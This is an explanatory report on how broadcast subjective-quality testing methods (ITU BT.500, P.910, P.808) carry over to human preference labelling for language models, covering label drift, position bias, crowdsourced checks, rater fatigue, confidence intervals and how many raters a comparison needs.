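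Raters also need a few items to get used to the scale. BT.500 recommends about five opening items in the first session and about three in each later one, and the analyst discards those ratings. At 23 seconds per trial, five items take about two minutes of a half-hour session. If raters need five minutes to compare two long responses, five opening pairs would take 25 minutes. A developer might therefore use them only when a rater joins or the guidelines change.

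Single-stimulus results depend strongly on the order of the clips, and ITU offers a slower version that reduces this effect. Raters see the whole set three times in different orders, and the analyst discards the ratings from the first round and averages those from the other two. No clip has the same position in two rounds or follows the same clip twice. This version takes 45 seconds per clip instead of 23.

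If every rater sees the items in the same order, averaging over raters does not remove order effects. BT.500 therefore calls for a random order, arranged so that tiredness and adaptation balance out between sessions. With four items and four raters, for instance, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every item in every position once. Each item also directly follows each of the others once, so no item benefits from always following a poor one.

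None of this makes a score an absolute measure. ITU considers it wrong to describe a score on the continuous quality scale even with the scale's own words, such as "good" or "fair", and advises laboratories to decide before the test what they will accept. A broadcaster that decided after seeing the scores could pick a word from the scale to justify almost any result.

### When the model improves between labelling rounds

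When a developer collects preference labels in several rounds, the context changes each time because the responses come from a newer model. Suppose raters mark the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better. In the first round, the gaps between the two responses' Bradley–Terry scores are evenly distributed from 0 to 3. The raters spread the three labels evenly over that range, so "slightly better" covers gaps up to 1, "better" covers 1 to 2, and "much better" covers 2 to 3.

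Training then removes the model's worst responses, and in the second round the gaps range only from 0 to 1.5. If the raters stretch the scale again, "slightly better" covers gaps up to 0.5 and "better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1. The new labels would look normal to the developer because each strength still accounts for a third of them.

The change matters if the developer uses the strengths in training. Suppose the margins for the three strengths are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the midpoints of the first round's gaps. A pair with a gap of 0.75 would have been "slightly better" in the first round and is "better" in the second, so its margin rises from 0.5 to 1.5. If the reward model already scores the gap correctly, the size of the label's gradient on each score rises from 0.44 to 0.68, so training would exaggerate the differences between the newer responses.

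A fixed set of anchor pairs would reveal the drift. The developer keeps some pairs from the first round and mixes them, unmarked, into every later one. In this example, four such pairs would produce these labels:

| Anchor pair | True gap | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Slightly better (1) | Slightly better (1) |
| 2 | 0.7 | Slightly better (1) | Better (2) |
| 3 | 0.9 | Slightly better (1) | Better (2) |
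| 4 | 1.2 | Better (2) | Much better (3) |
| Average strength | | 1.25 | 2.0 |

The responses in these pairs have not changed, so the rise from 1.25 to 2.0 must come from the raters or their surroundings. If the winners stay the same while the strengths rise, the raters are probably using the scale differently. If the winners change too, the raters may have adopted different criteria, perhaps because of new guidelines. Real labels are noisy, so each anchor pair needs several raters in every round, preferably raters who have not seen it before.

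Which anchor pairs to use depends on whether the developer wants to measure drift or prevent it. All four gaps in the table fall within the second round's range, so those pairs do not widen it. Adding pairs with gaps close to 3 would remind raters what "much better" used to mean and might stop the drift, as a full range does in a video test. The speech retest also exposed a weakness of old pairs. Two poor responses may start to look alike once better items surround them, which would partly hide the drift.

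The example assumes that raters stretch a comparison scale completely. Listeners rating speech stretched theirs only partly, so the real drift would probably be smaller. Recording only the winner avoids the problem of shifting strength ratings but loses the information those ratings carry.

### Whether raters favour the first or second response

Putting each version first equally often, as BT.500 advises, prevents a preference for one position from looking like a preference for one system.

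Position seems to have little effect on which chatbot response human raters prefer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that raters favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. It suggests that the second response may have come from stronger models more often, or that it may have made a stronger impression because raters read it later. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) may support the first explanation, because people there chose the second response almost exactly half the time when its position was random. In the same comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, chose the second response over 60% of the time.

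Even if position caused the whole 5.1-point difference, balancing the order would remove nearly all the harm. Ignoring ties, the difference is a split of about 52.6% to 47.4%, equivalent to adding 0.1 to the second response's Bradley–Terry score. A response whose score is one point higher should win 73.1% of comparisons. With the extra 0.1 for the second position, it would win 75.0% when second and 71.1% when first, which still averages 73.1%. But if a developer always showed the new model second, a model no better than the old one would win 52.6% of the time. Over 10,000 comparisons, that would look like a statistically significant improvement.

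An unbalanced order can also make it impossible to measure the effect of position. In *PerSo* (2026), people judged which of two persuaders had done better, but the correct answer was the second persuader in most of the items they saw. A rater who chose the second persuader more often might have favoured that position or might have judged the items correctly.

Repeating a pair in reverse order tests for position effects more directly. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with 15 pairs of model outputs per instruction and calculated the share of pairs on which each rater showed a bias. That share can overstate bias, because a rater who guesses will pick the same position both times on half the pairs. A rater who cannot decide on 6 of the 15 pairs would therefore seem to follow position on 3 of them, or 20%, without favouring either one. A rater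 who does favour one position would pick it both times on more pairs than the other position.

Position may matter more when people are working than when they are labelling. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected over 11,000 judgements from programmers choosing between two completions in their code editor. A programmer in a hurry might accept the first without reading the second, so *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only the cases in which the programmer accepted the second. This makes it more likely that the programmer compared the two, but a program that always picked the second would score 100% on this data unless someone shuffled the order again. The remaining records also can't be used to work out how often programmers accepted the first out of habit.

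## Do controlled rooms, training and short sessions matter, or can a crowd do the work?

The programmers who compared code completions in their own editors worked on whatever screen they had, at whatever hour. By contrast, the rules for a BT.500 laboratory fix what raters see, what they know beforehand and how long they work. Each rule removes a cause of low or erratic scores that is unrelated to the codec.

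### A standard viewing session

The room is dim because light falling on a screen turns black areas grey and hides faults in the shadows. The ITU's BT.500 calls for low lighting and dark matte walls, and sets the luminance of an inactive screen at 0.02 of its peak. The surface behind the screen should match the colour of the screen's reference white and have 0.15 of the screen's peak luminance. A tinted or very bright wall would change how the rater's eyes adapt, so the same picture would look different in two laboratories with different walls.

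The screen's peak luminance must be between 70 and 250 candelas per square metre, because a dim screen can hide faults. For tests in a simulated living room, the ITU allows up to 500, with 200 lux of light falling on the screen. It chose these values to be slightly more demanding than typical home conditions. Experimenters who use an ordinary television must also switch off its motion processing, or viewers will grade the effects of that processing along with the codec's damage.

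Viewing distance decides which faults a rater can see at all. Experimenters can use the distance that viewers prefer, or the distance at which two neighbouring pixels are one arc-minute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart at the eye. For a picture with N lines, the second distance is

distance / picture height = 1 / (N × tan(1/60°))

The viewing distance is 3.2 picture heights for 1,080 lines and 1.6 for 2,160. On a screen 60 cm high, the rater would sit 1.9 m away for 1,080 lines and 0.95 m away for 2,160. A rater much further back would miss the finest damage and rate the codec too highly.

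The experimenter tests each rater's eyesight and colour vision, and excludes anyone who worked on the system closely enough to know its details. The experimenter then explains the method, the grading scale, the timing and the kinds of fault that may appear. Training clips show the range and type of those faults but use different pictures from the test. A rater who had trained on a test clip would know where its faults appear and look for them there, unlike an ordinary viewer.

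The half-hour limit on sessions keeps tiredness from lowering the quality of later judgements. ITU also suggests repeating some items across sessions to check that raters are consistent.

### The same test in a laboratory and a cafeteria

Many of these rules cost money, and a large experiment suggests that some of them bring little benefit. In *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests*, Pinson, Janowski and colleagues (2012) had six laboratories in four countries run the same test across ten environments. Six were controlled rooms, though not all of them met ITU's specifications. The other four were public places, such as a cafeteria, where people walked past and talked. Raters in all ten graded the same 60 ten-second clips, with sound, from 1 to 5.

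The average scores from any two environments correlated at 0.93 to 0.99. The lowest correlations involved a cafeteria that closed after nine people had taken part. Among the six environments with at least 24 raters, every correlation was 0.96 or higher. Pinson and colleagues could not distinguish any effect of lighting, background noise, wall colour, monitor calibration or the rater's native language from ordinary differences between people. Among the controlled rooms, those that followed ITU's rules more closely did not produce scores that distinguished clips any better.

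Public places added some noise. About 22 raters in a public place distinguished as many pairs of clips as 15 in a controlled room, so testing in public required roughly 50% more raters. By extrapolation, 35 raters in public would match 24 in a controlled room. A developer may well spend less on the extra raters than on a controlled room.

The researchers excluded only one rater, who had misunderstood the instructions and graded how good the programmes were instead of how well the system reproduced them. That rater's scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the panel's average. Colour blindness mattered less. Two colour-blind raters in another group had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, although BT.500's eyesight tests would have screened them out.

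This result may not hold for preference labels, because the clips ranged from almost unwatchable to excellent, and a range that wide produces high correlations even when the scores are imprecise. Suppose the clips' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 grade, and each laboratory's averages carry independent errors of 0.25. The expected correlation between two laboratories is then 1/(1 + 0.25²), or 0.94. If the true scores vary by only 0.3, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0625), or 0.59. Pinson and colleagues saw this effect when they restricted their analysis to a narrower range of clips, and they accept that measuring small differences may still require a carefully controlled room. Two responses from one language model will often be close in quality, so they resemble the narrower range.

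The device affected ratings more than the room did. One group of people rated the clips in a controlled room and on a tablet in a public place, and the two sets of scores differed significantly. Catellier, Pinson and colleagues (2012) separated the effects of device and location in *Impact of Mobile Devices and Usage Location on Perceived Multimedia Quality*. Ratings from a laboratory and a simulated living room were statistically equivalent, but ratings of the same clips differed between mobile devices.

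ITU loosened its rules soon afterwards. *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* (Pinson and Janowski, 2014) describes P.913, a standard that gave experimenters more freedom over the environment but required them to report what they had done. ITU later discontinued P.913, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Video Quality Research on Subjective Testing*, but the 2023 edition of ITU's P.910 covers both controlled and uncontrolled environments.

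### How often two laboratories contradict each other

The 2023 edition of P.910 includes a disagreement rate to measure how often two laboratories would recommend different codecs, which a correlation does not show. It appears to be the measure that Pinson (2023) calls the disagree incidence rate in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*.

The calculation takes every possible pair of clips in the test. For each pair, each laboratory runs a t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain. There are four possible outcomes:

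| Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A better | A better | Agreed ranking |
| No significant difference | No significant difference | Agreed tie |
| A better | No significant difference | Unconfirmed |
| A better | B better | Disagreement |

The disagreement rate is the share of pairs with the last outcome. Pinson calculated it for 88 comparisons between laboratories, and it was nearly always tiny. A rate above 0.31% is unusual enough to investigate, and a rate above 1% indicates that the laboratories differed in their method, equipment, environment or raters. A test with 60 clips has 1,770 pairs, so five contradictions would be normal, but 18 would indicate such a difference.

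One comparison reached 1.82%. Pinson gives two possible explanations. The laboratories were known to have run the continuous quality scale differently, and raters may have swapped the marks for the two versions of a video, an error Pinson and Wolf had noticed. Swaps were easy to make because raters watched both versions before marking a paper sheet. Changing the question had a larger effect than changing the laboratory. Seven comparisons between rating methods exceeded 1%, including two between five-grade ratings and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the video was good enough for emergency services.

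The evidence for the thresholds is narrower than a total of 88 comparisons would suggest, because 69 of them come from two studies, the ten-environment experiment and VQEG's first trial. A weak test can also easily produce a low rate of contradictions. Two laboratories with five raters each would seldom find a significant difference, so they would seldom contradict each other. Laboratories should also report the share of unconfirmed pairs, which would reveal this problem.

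The disagreement rate also doesn't detect a shift in scores that leaves their order unchanged. In one study of consumer cameras, 4K and high-definition monitors produced disagreement rates of 0.02% or less, even though high-quality images scored about 0.2 of a grade higher on the 4K monitor.

A developer that uses two labelling companies could calculate the same rate by having both label a shared set of items. Each company would need several raters on each shared pair of responses, because a single label can't be tested for significance. The developer could instead check whether the companies rank whole models differently, but ten models make only 45 pairs, so one contradiction would be 2.2%. Pinson's thresholds suit tests with hundreds or thousands of pairs, and they may not hold for text.

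### Speech tests by crowds

In a crowdsourced test, the experimenter does not control the room. The experimenter posts short tasks on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and people complete them at home on their own equipment. *Perceptual Video Quality Assessment (2024)* says that crowds are easier to recruit and more diverse than laboratory panels, but that their data may be worse.

ITU has had a standard for crowdsourced speech tests, P.808, since 2018, and the current edition is *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). Because the experimenter cannot set up the room, the software has to test whether it is good enough. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, describe a version that anyone can run. New raters first take a hearing test. They then choose the better-sounding recording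 in each of four pairs, which is hard to do in a noisy room. A pass is valid for 30 minutes, and not repeating the test with every task cut the raters' total working time by 40%.

Experimenters can check raters' attention with two kinds of item. A gold item has a quality known to the experimenter, so a wildly wrong grade suggests that the rater was careless or had faulty equipment. A trap item contains an instruction to choose a particular grade, which only someone who pays attention will follow.

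To validate the system, Naderi and Cutler used a crowd to repeat a laboratory test of 50 telephone conditions. Each condition received 96 ratings, the same number as in the laboratory. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.954 and typically differed by 0.24 of a grade.

They also ran a second test of four programs that remove background noise, repeating it on five days with new raters each day. The same programs came first and last every day. The two in the middle were never more than 0.03 of a grade apart, and their order changed from day to day. The crowd's results were therefore repeatable for large differences, but five runs were not enough to show which of two nearly equal programs was better.

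Overall score levels also drifted between days. Subtracting the score of the unprocessed recording removed most of the drift and raised agreement on the actual values from 0.72 to 0.91, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer that pools absolute ratings from several weeks of crowd work could use a fixed reference item in the same way.

### Video tests by crowds

Video needs more checks than speech, since a screen can be too small, too dim or too close. Naderi and Cutler (2022), in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, built a crowdsourced version of P.910 in which almost every laboratory rule has a replacement:

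- **Colour vision.** The rater reads two plates from the standard test for colour blindness. In a trial with nearly 500 people, these two plates were 98% as good as the full set at sorting them.
- **Eyesight.** The rater adjusts a picture of a credit card on the screen until it matches a real one, which gives the size of a pixel. The software then draws broken rings of the right size, and the rater has to find the gap in three out of five.
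- **Brightness and room light.** The rater counts faint triangles and circles on grey squares. If the count is wrong, the rater adjusts the screen or the lighting and tries again.
- **Viewing distance.** The rater compares three pairs of images, with one image in each pair slightly blurred. Someone who notices the faintest blur is sitting too close, and someone who notices only the strongest is too far away.
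- **Training.** Clips covering the whole range of quality come first, and again every 60 minutes.
- **Attention.** Each session has ten ordinary clips, one gold clip and one trap clip, and experimenters should keep it under 15 minutes.

Naderi and Cutler used this system to repeat two laboratory tests of high-definition video, one of them five times with different raters. The correlations with the laboratory scores ranged from 0.917 to 0.970, and the five runs correlated with one another at 0.971 on average. About 29% of the submissions in those runs failed a check, so getting 30 usable ratings per clip requires collecting about 42.

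The absolute scores matched less well. For the codec settings in the repeated test, crowd and laboratory averages typically differed by 0.6 or 0.7 of a grade, and a linear correction reduced this to between 0.2 and 0.35. Even in a full test with every check, the crowd gave 16% of the clips a significantly different grade from the laboratory's, and half of those clips came from the two lowest bit rates. Naderi and Cutler suspect that screens caused the difference, because the laboratory used a 40-inch display while most of the crowd had laptops or desktop monitors.

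### Which checks matter most

Naderi and Cutler also calculated scores from the submissions that each check would have rejected:

| Submissions | Average ratings per clip | Correlation with laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 104 | 0.96 |
| Failed the brightness check | 17 | 0.89 |
| Took too long to play the clips | 8 | 0.62 |
| Failed the gold clip | 17 | 0.57 |
| Gave many clips in a row the same grade | 6 | 0.29 |

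The table exaggerates the value of the checks, because an average of six ratings would correlate less well than an average of 104 even if the raters were equally good. The fairest comparison is between the brightness check and the gold clip, which both left 17 ratings per clip. Ratings from people with poor lighting still came close to the laboratory's, but ratings from people who misjudged an obviously good or bad clip did not. This fits the cafeteria finding that understanding and attention matter more than the room.

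Removing a check from the whole test is a better experiment, and Naderi and Cutler did this for two checks. The correlation was 0.95 for the complete test, 0.91 without the screen calibration and 0.92 without the trap clips. They report both drops as statistically significant. But the correlation ranged from 0.917 to 0.964 across five identical runs of the complete test, so a single run of each version cannot show that the missing check caused the drop. The share of clips that differed significantly from the laboratory rose from 16% to 23% without calibration and to 29% without traps. This also suggests that the checks help, but it has the same weakness.

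Traps may also deter careless rating, since raters who expect them may pay more attention throughout. They may therefore help even when few submissions fail them. In the five speech runs, only eight submissions failed a trap, probably because raters had already seen a sample trap during training.

Naderi and Cutler add that the checks may look redundant if a dedicated group works in a suitable place with proper equipment. Many preference labels come from contractors who work on one project for months. A developer could reasonably test these contractors' equipment once but keep testing their attention throughout the project.

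### A labelling session for text and media

Raters can judge text without a dim room or a calibrated screen, provided they can read it comfortably, but the labelling tool should display responses as the product will. Language models mark headings, tables and formulas with symbols that a chat application turns into formatted text. If the tool shows the raw symbols, a well-organised response looks cluttered, and the rater may choose a plainer one because of clutter that users would not see. When raters compare images, video or speech, both items should also have the same size, resolution, frame rate and loudness, unless the developer is testing one of those properties.

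Both items should be complete before the rater sees either. In the crowdsourced video test, about a quarter of submissions originally had clips that played more than 15% longer than they should have, mostly because of slow connections. Downloading everything in advance cut that share to 5%. A chatbot response that appears word by word creates a similar problem, because the rater might prefer the faster model or learn to recognise it.

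A fixed layout prevents simpler mistakes. If one response fits on the screen and the other needs scrolling, a hurried rater may judge the second by its opening. Panels with the same width and font reduce that risk. Each voting button should be directly beside its response, so that raters don't swap their votes, as happened with marks on VQEG's paper sheets.

Raters should see worked examples before the first real item, using prompts that do not appear in the dataset. The examples should cover easy and difficult cases and make clear what the rater is judging. Someone who marks down an accurate summary because the article was dull is making the same mistake as the video rater who graded the programmes instead of how well they were reproduced. Examples can also bias raters. If the better response is the longer one in every example, raters will learn that the developer likes length.

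Gold items carry over easily, because the developer can take a good response, severely damage it and check that raters reject it. Traps are less dependable for text. A rater who secretly gives the work to a chatbot could still pass them, because the chatbot can read the hidden instruction too.

Strict time limits seem unnecessary. BT.500 fixes the voting time, but the ten-environment experiment did not limit it, and the crowdsourced video test also let raters replay clips, yet both produced repeatable scores. Raters replayed only 6.3% of the videos. For text, a deadline would penalise long responses and slow readers. It makes more sense to record how long each judgement takes and check any made too quickly for anyone to have read both responses.

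### Fatigue and the state of the rater

The half-hour limit is the hardest rule to apply to preference labelling. A rater who can grade 78 short clips in a session would finish only six pairs of long responses at five minutes each. A labelling company that followed the rule literally would spend much of its budget on starting and ending sessions. ITU states the limit without giving data on how quickly judgements get worse, and a limit set for watching short clips may be too strict or too loose for reading.

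Developers can seldom work out a better limit from the data they have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack time on task, breaks, workload and what the rater had seen earlier. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content or moderate websites, and less comes from people who rank responses.

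Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this missing information hides a bias. They hypothesize that stressful or distressing work gradually changes what raters prefer, and that raters under the same conditions change in the same direction. One sign of this bias might be a model that offers unusually intense and immediate emotional validation. The paper sets out definitions, five testable predictions and a plan for an audit and a pilot study, but it does not show that the bias exists in any dataset or model.

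The mathematical part of the argument is sound, and an invented example shows why it would matter. Suppose rested raters prefer a careful response to a soothing one with a Bradley–Terry gap of 1, so they choose the careful response 73% of the time. Strained raters have the opposite preference and choose the careful response 27% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from strained raters, the careful response wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 59% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.37. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1.

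Ordinary tiredness would do less damage. If those 30% of labels were random guesses, the careful response would win 66% of comparisons and the learned gap would be 0.67. Random guessing can only shrink the gap, but a shared change in preference would reverse it once strained raters supplied more than half the labels.

A developer could measure ordinary fatigue by showing raters some pairs twice. Assume that an attentive rater always repeats the same choice and an inattentive one guesses. If the rater is attentive for a share f of judgements, the expected share of repeated choices that match is

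a = (1 + f²) / 2, so f = √(2a − 1)

Repeated pairs give an estimate of attention if we assume that raters choose consistently when attentive and guess at random otherwise. If a rater's choices match on 90% of the pairs repeated within the first hour, the rater was attentive about 89% of the time. If only 75% match in the fourth hour, the estimate falls to 71%. Real raters also waver on close pairs, so the change over the day is more informative than either figure alone. The two showings should be far enough apart that the rater does not remember the first answer.

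Repeated pairs are not enough to test for a shared change in preference, because a strained rater could still be perfectly consistent. The developer would have to log breaks and earlier tasks, assign raters at random to different workloads, and give every group the same pairs. Random assignment is necessary because people who volunteer for long shifts may already have different preferences.

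## How many raters does an item need, and how wide is the error bar?

Even rested, attentive raters grade the same clip differently, so a panel's average depends partly on who was on it. BT.500 therefore requires a 95% confidence interval with every mean score. A single preference label cannot have a confidence interval, because one choice is not enough to estimate how much raters would differ.

### How BT.500 calculates the interval

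Suppose a very large panel would give a clip an average grade of μ, and individual grades scatter around μ with a standard deviation of S. If the ratings are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of their sum is N × S². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves S²/N, so the average has a standard deviation of S/√N. Averages of independent ratings roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The interval is therefore

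MOS ± 1.96 × S / √N

The analyst estimates S from the panel's own grades by adding up their squared distances from the mean, dividing by N − 1 and taking the square root.

A typical S on the five-grade scale is 0.8. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) reports an average variance of 0.64, the square of 0.8, across 18 tests of speech, images and video. With that value, the interval is ±0.40 for 15 raters and ±0.32 for 24. The interval narrows only with the square root of N, so ±0.2 would take 62 raters and ±0.1 would take 246.

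The formula treats S as known, but a small panel gives only a rough estimate of it. Student's t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number, 2.14 for 15 raters. This widens the interval from ±0.40 to ±0.44 for 15 raters and from ±0.32 to ±0.34 for 24. In another standard, P.1401, the ITU advises using Student's t for fewer than 30 ratings, as Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2018) note in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*.

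If a laboratory repeated a test many times with new raters, about 95% of its intervals would contain μ. The interval does not account for errors that the whole panel shares. If the screen is too dim, everyone misses the same faults, and a larger panel produces a narrower interval around the same wrong score.

If the errors in two clips' average scores are independent, their variances add, so the interval for the difference between the scores is √2 times as wide as the interval for one clip, or ±0.57 with 15 raters. Suppose one clip scores 3.0 and another 3.7. Their separate intervals, 2.6 to 3.4 and 3.3 to 4.1, overlap, but the difference of 0.7 is still significant because it exceeds 0.57.

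The interval for the difference between two clips' scores can be narrower when the same people grade both, because each rater's strictness cancels out. If strictness contributed 0.25 to the total variance of 0.64, the interval would shrink from ±0.57 to ±0.45.

### When 15 raters are too few

BT.500 sets a minimum of 15 raters unless the chosen method specifies another number. An exploratory study can use fewer, but it should then be identified as "informal". The standard does not derive the figure of 15. According to the standard, the number needed depends on the sensitivity and reliability of the method and on the size of the effect the experimenter is looking for, so 15 raters may be too few for small differences.

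Pinson measured how small a difference real tests can detect. In 91 datasets of five-grade ratings, she grouped pairs of clips by the difference between their scores and ran a t-test on each pair. She looked for the difference at which 95% of pairs were significantly different. This threshold was very rarely 0.3 grades or less. Speech tests tended to detect smaller differences, perhaps because speech clips resemble one another more than videos do. The threshold was highest, at 1.3 grades, in audiovisual tests where the sound could be good while the picture was bad.

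According to the software company Fora Soft, the 2023 edition of P.910 sets a minimum of 24 raters in a laboratory and 35 elsewhere, and puts the detectable difference at about 0.7 with 15 raters and 0.5 with 24. The formula gives similar results. With S = 0.8 and Student's t, two averages have to differ by 0.60 with 15 raters and 0.47 with 24.

An experimenter also has to consider how often a test would miss a real difference. If the true difference is exactly at the threshold for significance, luck will push the measured difference below it about half the time. The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and experimenters usually aim for 80%. To detect a difference of D between two conditions, a test needs roughly

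N = 2 × (S × (zα + zβ) / D)²

where zα is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and zβ is 0.84 for 80% power. With S = 0.8, detecting a full grade takes about 10 raters and detecting half a grade takes about 40.

Those numbers assume a single comparison. If all the clips in a 60-clip test were equally good, comparing all 1,770 pairs at a 5% risk each would produce about 88 false differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the risk for each falls from 5% to 0.05%, and zα rises to 3.48. Detecting a full grade then takes 24 raters instead of 10. Student's t raises these numbers to about 27 and 12. Detecting half a grade would take nearly 100 raters.

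Brunnström and Barkowsky (2018), in *Statistical quality of experience analysis*, used this kind of calculation to check ITU's minimum of 15 raters. They concluded that 15 are unlikely to be enough when an experimenter corrects for many comparisons and wants reasonable power, and that the 24 used by VQEG are more likely to be enough. Robitza's *Number of Subjects Calculator* is an online tool based on their method. The example above uses its default settings, which are a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of one grade, 100 comparisons and 80% power.

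An experimenter can avoid much of this by choosing the comparisons in advance. Testing 10 new codec settings against the current one takes 10 comparisons, while testing all 11 against one another takes 55. The same applies to a developer who tests 10 new versions of a model and only needs to know whether any of them beats the current one.

### Where the formula fails

BT.500 says its confidence interval holds if the individual scores meet "certain requirements". Ratings on a five-grade scale often don't meet them, because raters can't score below 1 or above 5.

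The interview clip at 6 megabits per second, from the example in the first section, received grades of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 4.4, and the 95% confidence interval from Student's t distribution runs from 3.72 to 5.08, although the scale ends at 5. Hoßfeld and colleagues say that cutting such an interval off at 5 is incorrect.

A more serious problem arises when every rater gives the same grade. Suppose each rater has a 95% chance of giving a clip a 5 and a 5% chance of giving it a 4, so its true mean is 4.95. There is a 46% chance that all 15 raters give it a 5. S is then zero, and the formula gives an interval of 5.0 ± 0. The "95%" interval therefore misses the true mean at least 46% of the time.

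Hoßfeld and colleagues found the same failure in simulations. They generated ratings for 101 conditions spread across the scale, repeated this 200 times, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true mean:

| Interval | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst condition | Share running off the scale | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (BT.500) | 92% | 55% | 8% | 0.68 |
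| Student's t | 93% | 55% | 9% | 0.72 |
| Wilson | 97% | 93% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97% | 93% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Jeffreys | 95% | 92% | 0% | 0.68 |

Statisticians designed the last three intervals for proportions, such as the share of coin tosses that come up heads. To apply them to ratings, Hoßfeld and colleagues treated each five-grade rating as four yes-or-no trials. A grade of 4 counts as three successes, and a 5 counts as four. The interview clip's five ratings become 17 successes in 20 trials, or 85%. In its simplest form, the Wilson interval for that proportion is 64% to 95%, which corresponds to 3.56 to 4.79 on the five-grade scale. The interval rightly extends further below the mean rating of 4.4 than above it, because the true score has more room to be lower than higher.

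These intervals are too conservative when raters mostly agree. In a second simulation, raters used only the grades 2, 3 and 4. The Wilson interval contained the true mean almost every time, but its average width was 0.87, compared with 0.48 for the BT.500 interval. The BT.500 interval was again unreliable in some conditions, and in the worst one it contained the true mean only 28% of the time. Hoßfeld and colleagues recommend the three conservative intervals for small panels, and add that recruiting more raters is the most effective way to narrow any of them.

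Another objection to averaging grades is that it assumes equal steps between them. Raters may not see the step from "fair" to "good" as the same size as the step from "good" to "excellent". Seufert (2020), in *Statistical methods and models based on quality of experience distributions*, argues that a MOS can mislead for this reason and proposes reporting the whole distribution of grades. Brunnström and Barkowsky compared the t-test, which uses averages, with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the grades. The two tests gave nearly the same results when the correction covered few comparisons, but when it covered many, clearly more differences were significant under the t-test.

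### How the spread depends on the average

The limits of the scale also mean that S cannot be the same for every clip. A clip can average 5.0 only if every rater gives it a 5, so S must be zero there. At an average of 3.0, raters could all give a 3, or half could give a 1 and half a 5. In 2011, Hoßfeld and two co-authors proposed that, within one experiment, the variance follows a simple curve:

S² = a × (MOS − 1) × (5 − MOS)

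The constant a runs from 0, where raters agree perfectly, to 1, where they split between the two ends of the scale. Treating each rating as four yes-or-no trials gives a = 0.25. Pieper and Voran report that fits to 28 sets of real ratings had a median of 0.24, though six sets of image ratings had a lower median of 0.15. With a = 0.25, BT.500's formula gives these intervals:

| MOS | S | 15 raters | 24 raters |
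|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.00 | ±0.51 | ±0.40 |
| 4.0 | 0.87 | ±0.44 | ±0.35 |
| 4.5 | 0.66 | ±0.33 | ±0.26 |
| 4.8 | 0.44 | ±0.22 | ±0.17 |

The curve lets an experimenter estimate S before collecting any ratings. For the same precision, a test of mediocre clips needs more than twice as many raters as a test of clips that score 4.5. In 17 of Pieper and Voran's 18 tests, the average variance was a little lower than a = 0.25 implies, perhaps because raters keep the extreme grades for extreme clips.

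The constant *a* can also reveal problems with a test. Hoßfeld and colleagues advise checking the design if it exceeds 0.25, because something other than the tested condition may be influencing raters. A study of web browsing found a value of 0.27, and gaming studies have found similar values. In ratings of chatbot responses, a high value might mean that raters are judging different things, such as accuracy and friendliness.

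### Error bars for a vote

When raters choose between two responses, the score is the share who chose the first, and the Wilson interval applies directly. If a share p of n raters chose it, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. It contains every true share for which the observed vote would not be surprising.

If 10 of 15 raters prefer response A, the Wilson interval for the share of all raters who would prefer A is 42% to 85%. Since this includes 50%, the vote doesn't show which response is preferred. In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap between the scores could be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.7. A vote of 11 to 4 is also inconclusive (48% to 89%), and 12 to 3 is the closest vote by 15 raters whose interval excludes 50%. If the split stayed at two to one, the panel would need 36 raters, voting 24 to 12, for the interval to exclude 50%.

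A panel large enough to grade a video clip is often too small to settle a close comparison between two responses. But a developer collecting training data can accept some wrong labels, so settling every comparison matters less than how often a small panel picks the response that a very large panel would pick.

If each rater picks the majority's choice with probability p, independently of the others, three raters find it by majority vote with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term covers unanimous votes and the second covers votes of two to one. The same reasoning gives the figures for larger panels:

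| One rater picks the majority's choice | 3 raters | 5 raters | 15 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| 65% | 72% | 76% | 89% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99.6% |

Additional raters help least on the closest pairs. On a pair with 55% agreement, a panel of 15 does only as well as one rater does on a pair with 65% agreement.

The middle row overstates how often a panel picks the majority's choice if 65% is an average over easy and hard pairs. Suppose raters pick the majority's choice 75% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half. A single rater still picks it 65% of the time overall, but a panel of 15 picks it only 82% of the time, compared with 89% if every pair were equally hard.

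A developer can get the result of a three-rater vote with fewer judgements by asking two raters first and bringing in a third only if they disagree. If 65% of raters would choose the same response in each pair, the first two disagree on 45.5% of pairs, so this takes an average of 2.46 judgements per pair instead of 3.

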